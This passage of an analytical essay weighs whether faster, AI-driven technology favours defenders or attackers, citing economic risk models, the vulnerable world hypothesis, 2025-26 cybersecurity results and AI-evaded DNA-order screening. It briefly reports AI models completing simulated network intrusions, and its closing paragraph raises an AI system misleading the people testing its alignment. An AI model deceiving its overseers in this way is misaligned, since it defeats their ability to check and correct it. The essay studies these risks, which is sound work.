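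A much smaller acceleration has the same effect. The remedy starts with a four-year lead in research, which shrinks as research speeds up, but the three-year deployment lag doesn't. Once research is more than a third faster, the lead is shorter than the lag. To keep the original order at ten times the speed, people would have to complete deployment in less than five months.

The example favors the attacker because it assumes that an attack can be deployed without delay. In reality, attackers also need time to get equipment and practice, and a government that wants missiles has to build factories. But one working weapon may be enough to do harm, while a vaccine or a software fix has to reach most of the people at risk.

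MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this sort of unevenness "asymmetric acceleration". They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, mainly because AI's total intellectual work is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. People would still think and learn at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep to their usual timetables.

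They illustrate this by imagining the past century at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. Another way to picture the speedup is to imagine technology changing at its actual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

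Research would not speed up evenly either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that depend mainly on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. This would put defense against biological threats at a disadvantage if software helps to design a pathogen but the countermeasure has to go through human trials. A computer worm and the patch that stops it are both software, so research on each should speed up by similar amounts, although installing the patch would still take time.

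In 2026, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, raised a similar objection to the hope that AI will cure cancer. She argued that data, trials and incentives limit cures more than intelligence does. Even a brilliant researcher can't analyse tumour samples that no hospital has collected, or find out this year whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years. A company also has little reason to pay for a trial of an old drug that it can't patent, even if the drug looks promising.

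The best reply is that intelligence can loosen these limits. Only about one in twenty cancer drugs that enter human trials is approved, so a better way of choosing candidates could produce several times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials. Testing can also be faster than usual. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken years. Governments saved much of that time by paying for production in advance and letting companies overlap the stages of testing.

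That reply shows how cancer patients could benefit, but it gives the remedy argument less support. Choosing better drugs increases the number of cures without making each trial much shorter, and against a new danger the date of the first remedy matters more than how many follow. The vaccine is a better precedent because people did shorten the deployment lag. Even so, nearly all of the eleven months went on testing, production and approval, and well over a million people died in the meantime. Some of the delay was procedural. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to publish at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

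### Growth and the demand for safety

Economists have a more hopeful argument for speed, which is that it makes societies richer and that richer societies spend more on staying alive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it out in stages, beginning with a model in which nobody does anything about risk. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe per year, is δ(A), where A is the level of technology. The total risk, X, adds up the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there:

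X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X), so a total risk X of 0.1 means about a 90 per cent chance of survival. Doubling Ȧ halves the time spent at every level of technology, which halves X.

If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't make the outcome worse. If it does become safe enough, X is finite and going faster reduces it. Stopping altogether eventually leads to catastrophe in this model, because the world then faces the same positive risk every year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to the technology of 1924. The risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again.

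The conclusion holds only if technology is on its way to becoming safe, and the first model gives no reason to expect that. The second model supplies one. Society can now consume less than it is able to, either by banning dangerous products or by paying for protection such as disease monitoring. If x is the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the hazard is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

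where k is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly technology becomes more dangerous if people do nothing about it, and β measures how much they reduce the danger by giving up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society can make itself safer without becoming poorer if it spends all the gains from new technology on safety. They also assume a planner who chooses x as well as possible, though not necessarily one who cares much about the distant future.

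What happens next depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. People close to the ceiling gain little from another car but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so they give up more and more consumption for safety.

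If γ is above 1, the hazard first rises with technology and later falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern economists have proposed for pollution, in which countries get dirtier as they industrialise and cleaner once they are rich. If γ is 1 or below, the hazard does not fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Most estimates in economics put γ above 1. Health spending also fits the general idea, since Americans devoted about 5 per cent of national income to health in 1960 and devote more than three times that share today. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says the models predict a "pivot to safety" and seem consistent with the data.

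To illustrate the curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a current hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years before falling, and humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump forward of ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Permanently doubling the growth rate, however, would at least halve the total risk, raising the chance of survival to about 81 per cent or more. Most of the risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rises by 2 per cent a year on the way up and eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year.

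These results assume that growth speeds up everything relevant to risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how they can fail when it doesn't. Let the hazard be technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1+t)^2, where t is time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If technology instead grows as (1+t)^1.5 and the safety factor is unchanged, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. As in the example of the attack and its remedy, the danger speeds up while the safety measures keep to a fixed timetable.

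The planner is the other weak point. A real government that pays for protection against a worldwide catastrophe bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, so even a rich government may spend too little. Military rivalry makes this worse, because more wealth can then pay for more weapons. One contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, argued that fear of conquest can make a country spend on dangerous technology however rich it is.

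Americans kept burning leaded petrol while they became several times richer. The clean-air law that began to remove it did come when the country was rich, as the Kuznets curve would suggest. Wealth probably does increase the demand for safety, but the delay can be long, and a civilisation-ending harm would not leave half a century for that demand to take effect.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also deny that the result is an argument against regulation, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They cite Andreessen's manifesto as an example of opposition to strict AI rules that their paper does not support.

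### Risk from the step itself

Faster progress reduces state risk almost by definition, because it shortens exposure. For dangers that come from making discoveries, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the rate of technological progress. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, so speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is above 1, making discoveries in quick succession is more dangerous than spacing them out. That seems plausible when people need the results of one experiment to make the next one safe.

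A planner who responds well to risk weakens this effect. Once society is paying for safety, faster progress still reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. The limit is this high partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases works like that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

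In a revision under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that growth can be too fast if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, although some growth is still safer than none as long as any state risk exists.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept for the benefits of AI, leaving out existing dangers. In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a fixed yearly chance, δ, of killing everyone. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by δ. Jones puts the American value at about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is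 about $40,000.

If δ is 1 per cent, people should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life reaches 10. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one in three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years and involves a 4 per cent risk, because the value of life rises faster as people get richer. If δ is 2 per cent, they should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up these two risk levels, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

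His second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption and asks for the largest that would be worth taking:

| What AI brings | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth hardly changes the result, because there is a limit to how much it can improve welfare. Longer life matters a great deal, since a smaller chance of dying from disease directly offsets a chance of dying from AI. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medicine, the part of the case to which Javorsky's objection applies.

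Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, and says that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added safety progress to the model. According to an August 2025 correction, an error in the original code affected the results on pauses, and the new code found some worthwhile pauses that the old code missed.

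### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) is much more favourable to speed than he was in his book twelve years earlier. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could develop cures for nearly everything that kills them.

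He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. On average they can expect about 40 more years. If medicine kept everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence at once therefore increases their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

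Few people would take a 96 per cent chance of death for a small chance of a very long life. Bostrom's later models allow for this by giving less weight to each extra year when a life is already long. They also let safety improve while people wait. In a simplified example, someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk of death and that another year's work would reduce it to 18 per cent. The chance of surviving both the year and the launch is then 0.975 × 0.82, or 80 per cent, which is no better than launching now. If the year's work would halve the risk to 10 per cent, waiting raises the chance of survival to 88 per cent.

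The result changes greatly if future generations count. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so the risk of waiting becomes the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, instead of 2.5 per cent a year. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk of the launch by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on this basis. The disagreement about speed is therefore largely about whose survival counts, and better forecasts of AI would not settle it.

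*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If such people are in charge of AI, giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since they might launch sooner.

In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have a system capable of AGI, then pausing before they release it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the real system instead of weaker predecessors and use its abilities in their work. The easiest improvements would come within weeks or months, and progress would then gradually slow. In many of his scenarios, the best pause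 lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth hurrying through the period before the pause to reach this productive stage sooner.

This timetable applies the remedy argument's second premise, since the dangerous system itself speeds up the work of making it safe. It works only if developers can pause when the system is most valuable and their rivals are closest behind. Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good, and that safety tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

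Bostrom's critics doubt that the exercise should influence policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper in support of acceleration, even though its calculation sets aside nearly every moral and practical problem. A reply there, apparently from Bostrom, says that he does not endorse the narrow viewpoint as the correct one, but that a difficult ethical question may be easier to answer one part at a time. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that the 97 per cent figure is not advice about what risk to take.

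Bostrom's timetable depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) makes this rate the central unknown in a model of a single AI company. Every month that a powerful system is in use adds state risk, and every advance to a stronger system adds step risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. In this model, a delay makes people safer only if the company uses it for safety research.

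Gan's numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. They imply a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI for good if the company develops it at full speed. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research for a time and then start developing stronger systems. Available computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can keep to the original pace of development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use some of the others to continue the safety work. One version of this plan reduces the estimated risk to 8 per cent.

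The plan must also keep monthly risk within a limit and delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival does not overtake the company. To meet both conditions, safety research must be able to halve the danger nearly six times before the final system arrives. Gan assumes that each halving takes about three months when the company devotes all its computing power to safety research. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both conditions.

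## Does the same technology help defenders more than attackers?

Leaded petrol did enormous harm, but nobody was trying to make it more harmful. Many other dangers involve an opponent who can buy the same tools as the defender and adapt when the defender improves. In those cases, a new technology may make a remedy easier to find and still leave people worse off, because it helps the attacker more than the defender.

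The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. Scholars of war developed the idea to explain when countries could seize territory. If a state must spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance favours defence by three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio may change when both sides spend more. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little, because an invader can go round it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. In 1940 the German army went round the Maginot Line, France's fortifications along part of its eastern border. France had not extended them along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost.

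AI lets both attackers and defenders do more of what they already do, such as searching code for flaws or operating drones. Whether that helps defenders depends on how close their defenses already are to having no gaps.

### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains N flaws that its developers don't know about. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, both searching at random, and a flaw is useful to attackers only if the defenders have missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

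S = A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can exceed N. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so defenders' work barely hinders attackers, and better tools mostly help the attackers. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvements leave attackers with fewer they can use, because defenders have found most of them. Richer attackers, too, can use only the flaws that defenders miss. If attackers find all 100 flaws and defenders find 90, only ten remain useful.

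In real programs, unlike this one, programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear. The two sides may also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. This overlap seems to have been small among human researchers. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6 per cent of them in a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimised search tools might find the same flaws more often than people do.

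The model is also too optimistic in treating a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. If defenders repair only a fraction r of the flaws they find, and users install every repair, attackers can use A × (1 − rD/N) flaws. The share of flaws that defenders repair therefore matters as much as the number they find. If both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws and the defenders repair half of theirs, attackers can use about 50 instead of nine. If r is one half or less, improving the search tools that both sides share keeps increasing the number of flaws attackers can use until both sides have found every flaw.

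### When defenders can cover everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together ensure that growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later:

1. A defender who fully covers a point of attack can nearly always hold it.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. Before then, the attacker can profit from the gaps.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails at every point.

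Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and too many at once would get in one another's way. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles, a defender divides D interceptors equally among them, and each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its missile. If every missile that gets through hits its target, the expected number of hits is A × (1 − P)^(D/A). With two interceptors for each missile and P at 80 per cent, ten missiles produce 0.4 hits and 100 missiles produce four, so when both sides spend ten times as much, the damage also grows tenfold. Drones may be easier to stop than missiles, since defensive drones could hover near the target and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

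### Dangers that may have no defence

Long-range missiles are expensive, so few governments have them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a comparably destructive weapon were cheap. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

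Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it took only glass, metal and a battery. The physicists who discovered this could not have kept it secret for long, because others would have found it independently. They could not have warned their colleagues effectively without spreading the idea. Governments could not have removed all the world's glass and metal. Most people would never have used such a weapon, but a few hundred who did could have destroyed as many cities.

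Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

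Cheap weapons are only one way a new technology could lead to disaster. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, whichever superpower struck first might have escaped retaliation, so each would have had reason to fear waiting. A discovery could also cause a disaster by accident. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not, but scientists can make serious mistakes in such predictions. In 1954, American scientists expected a test bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

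Bostrom's account is compatible with the argument that technology can supply remedies. A dangerous discovery begins a period of vulnerability, which can end when people have a protective technology that makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world remains permanently vulnerable.

The easy bomb is close to what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin. He notes that a recipe that is ruinous in one setting may be harmless in another. A pathogen that would kill much of one population may not harm people who are already immune, and long-range missiles would matter less if a working shield had come first. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against in every setting. He also worries about self-replicating machines, and cites the great oxygenation event as a natural precedent, when microbes that released oxygen spread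 so widely that they transformed the atmosphere.

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden expects rapid technological growth to make products, including weapons, cheaper and more effective. He can easily imagine physical defences against the spread of a deadly pandemic, but he doesn't know what would give people a cheap and convenient defence against a nearby nuclear explosion.

Whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers depends on how much happens between the attack and the harm. A pandemic spreads from person to person over weeks or months, and people can interrupt it at many points. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once people block more than two-thirds of those infections. Two measures that each halve transmission would be enough, since together they would cut the average from 3 new infections per case to 0.75.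 A nuclear explosion does most of its damage in seconds, so defenders have to act before it, mainly by guarding the plutonium and uranium. That has worked fairly well, since nine states have nuclear weapons and apparently no terrorist group does. But it works because those materials happen to be scarce, and more technology could make them easier to produce.

### Replies to the vulnerable world hypothesis

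Catherine Brewer objects in *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and she questions whether we have to assume that technological development will continue. Her first point is true and reassuring about weapons that need many users, but less so about weapons that need only one. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person, a hundred or a million. With that much uncertainty, halving the number would prevent devastation in only a few of the possible cases.

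A more optimistic reply is that every dangerous technology has several possible antidotes. Vaccines, better masks and stronger immune systems could each defeat an engineered disease, and stronger buildings or more scattered cities would reduce the damage from bombs. Exploring many lines of research at once makes people more likely to find an antidote before or alongside the danger. This is a good reason not to assume that a dangerous discovery must be fatal, but it leaves out the time needed to put an antidote in place. Rebuilding the world's cities, for instance, would take generations.

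Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. New technologies build on existing ones through many explicable steps, so he thinks people could map which lines of research lead towards dangerous inventions and avoid them. He compares this to car repair, where a breakdown might seem hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a good mechanic knows where to look because he has a mental map of the parts. Ćirković offers the mapping as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. It would help with dangers that experts can foresee, but the map would also be useful to anyone looking for a weapon. Bostrom's physicists faced the same problem when they tried to warn their colleagues.

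Much of the criticism concerns Bostrom's remedy. To show what reliable prevention might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance and global government, to be weighed against dangers that he acknowledges but mostly leaves aside. Critics answer that a state with such powers could cause a catastrophe, as totalitarian governments have done. Ćirković adds that repression may create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible enough to count against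 monitoring everyone.

Protection, where possible, may also be a better use of the money. The same $140 a year would buy each person several reusable respirators, which filter the air whether or not the authorities have identified the attacker.

### Computer security in 2025 and 2026

Software should be one of the better cases for defenders, because each program has a finite number of flaws and a repair is very easy to copy. Earlier tools for finding flaws are an encouraging precedent. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of random or altered data to see whether it crashes. Attackers can use one as easily as developers can, but by 2023 Google's free fuzzing service had helped open-source projects find and repair more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

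AI can now write the repairs as well. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software and supplied repairs for 11. These are good results, but the people who maintain a program may still reject a repair that passed the contest's tests.

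Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, began with many more flaws. Its partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. When Anthropic announced the programme in April 2026, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. That percentage was bound to rise, because many of the discoveries were recent and people had to check each report before sending it on, but it shows that the model was finding flaws much faster than developers were repairing them.

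Developers with enough staff can repair vulnerabilities quickly. Mozilla said later that month that its new version of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Its engineers argued that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders could now hope to find them all, which is the outcome that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But Firefox has paid security engineers and usually updates itself. Volunteers maintain much of the world's other software, and many old devices have no maintainer.

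OpenAI runs a comparable programme for defenders, called Daybreak. The benefit of these programmes depends on how defenders use their head start, because other people will eventually have similar models. It also depends on having enough people to assess the models' findings. Daniel Stenberg leads the project behind curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data. In 2025 his team made about 50 fixes after a researcher used AI tools to examine curl's code. But other people sent so many worthless AI-written reports that in January 2026 he ended the project's cash rewards for finding flaws.

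Attackers have gained too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed about ten with the same computing budget. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too.

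The institute's network had no human defenders, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show that AI can attack a poorly defended network from start to finish, but they don't show how well it would do against a well-defended one. Many real networks are poorly defended. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing most of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords the model reported obtaining didn't work. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real systems during tests.

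### Repairs and the people who install them

A repair can put users in danger before it protects them. Attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one, see what the developer changed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes that comparison faster. Even before the latest models, attackers were usually quicker than users, as these figures show:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
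| AI systems write a repair (DARPA's 2025 final) | about 45 minutes on average |
| Attackers first exploit a flaw after its repair is available (Mandiant, for 2023) | 5 days on average |
| Organisations install half of the repairs for flaws that attackers already exploit (Verizon, 2024) | about 55 days |

The figures come from different samples, and the second covers only flaws that somebody attacked. The trend is still worrying, since the security firm Mandiant's average had been 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Writing repairs faster does little to narrow this gap, because most of the delay comes after the repair is written. A hospital has to check that an update won't disable a scanner, and a factory may have to stop production to install one.

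The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the harm such a delay can do. The US National Security Agency had discovered a flaw in Windows and kept it for its own use, until hackers obtained and published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a free repair in March, but many organisations had not installed it, and some of their machines were so old that Microsoft no longer routinely supported them. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

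Automatic updates shorten the delay, but a bad one can disable many computers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, proposes a "fragile world hypothesis", in which a certain type of complexity is itself a source of catastrophic risk. The CrowdStrike failure fits that concern because so many organisations relied on the same protection. Developers can limit the damage by sending an update to a few machines first, but the others then have to wait for it.

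In computer security, the argument that a technology can remedy the problems it creates is therefore stronger in the long run than in the short run. If somebody maintains a piece of software and can update it quickly, AI gives defenders a realistic chance of finding flaws faster than programmers add them. With other software, AI mainly helps attackers until someone repairs, replaces or disconnects the equipment running it.

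### Biology

A program might have 100 flaws, but the number of possible proteins is practically unlimited, so defenders cannot list every dangerous one. They can, however, monitor the places where a design has to be made into a physical substance.

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to compare orders with known toxins and pathogens. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, working mainly at Microsoft, tested this safeguard in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, but did not make any of the proteins. They aimed to change the sequence that the software examines while keeping the protein's likely function. Existing screening software could not reliably detect the altered versions.

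The researchers then worked confidentially with the software's suppliers on a repair. The improved programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. This example strongly supports the remedy argument, since researchers used AI to find a weakness that AI had created and dealt with it before telling the public. The remaining 3 per cent still matters because someone could submit many designs, though without knowing which would work. Better software also doesn't help when DNA suppliers don't screen orders, and most countries don't legally require them to. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

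Having the material also does not make someone able to use it. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. After eight weeks, 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the others had completed the central sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

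The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides no evidence that those models turned novices into capable virologists, but its results are compatible with a modest benefit or even a large one. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer models. The need for manual skill has so far protected people, much as the scarcity of uranium has, but nobody can be sure how long that protection will last.

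The same research also produces remedies. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked, and mixtures of these overcame strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus. Such treatments might one day help with antibiotic resistance. The scientists had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the model's training data, because designing a useful virus takes much the same ability as designing a harmful one.

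Some physical defences do not depend on recognising the pathogen. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages airborne microbes but hardly penetrates human skin or eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues used such lamps to reduce airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by more than 98 per cent. The light should work about as well against a new pathogen as against a familiar one, and nobody can use the lamps as a weapon. Defenders who cannot list every possible pathogen may still be able to protect the few routes by which pathogens enter the body.

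Far-ultraviolet light is not yet a proven remedy for a pandemic. Evidence that it reduces infections in ordinary buildings is much thinner than the evidence from test chambers. The lamps also produce some ozone, which harms the lungs, so rooms need adequate ventilation. The greatest difficulty may be getting people to install the lamps before an outbreak, because a building's owner would pay for them while most of the benefit would go to visitors and the people they might otherwise infect. AI might help design a cheaper lamp, but owners would still have to pay for it.

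### What makes a domain favourable to defenders

The cases differ mainly in whether defenders can cover the ways in, and in how much damage a single failure does:

| Danger | Can defenders cover the ways in? | What does one failure cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a well-maintained browser | Nearly, if they find flaws faster than programmers add them | Usually a limited loss, until the next update |
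| Flaws in abandoned devices | No, because nobody supplies repairs | Depends on what the device controls |
| An airborne pandemic | Partly, which may be enough | One more infection, if most others fail to spread |
| Nuclear missiles | Probably not | A city |
| A bomb that anyone could make | No | A city |

Whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers depends only partly on the relative cost of attack and defence. Releasing a pathogen could cost far less than protecting billions of people from it. But the people who want protection are far more numerous and have far more money than those who want a pandemic, so an expensive defence can still be affordable. Defenders can also share a good repair or a lamp design, whereas criminals and hostile governments often have to hide their work from one another. These advantages help little if the defence must stop every attack, as with missiles,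 because money can't make up for the damage from one that gets through.

Whether general improvements in AI favour defenders or attackers therefore depends on the situation. They help defenders most where one piece of work protects many people, users can adopt it quickly, and partial success still prevents most of the harm. They help attackers most where defenders must act separately in thousands of places and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

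Attackers can also choose where to strike. If browsers become very hard to break into, criminals can turn to old hospital equipment or trick an employee into revealing a password. If a society uses AI to remove nearly all the flaws from its best software, attacks may shift to other targets, so the security of the weakest systems it depends on can matter more than the average level of security.

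## Can AI be used to make AI safe?

Mozilla's engineers could check each flaw that an AI model reported in Firefox, so they did not have to trust the model. Researchers who want AI to help with alignment are in a harder position, because the system they use may have the fault they want to correct and may also help produce the evidence that the correction worked. Unlike a harmful refrigerant, such a system could mislead the people testing it.

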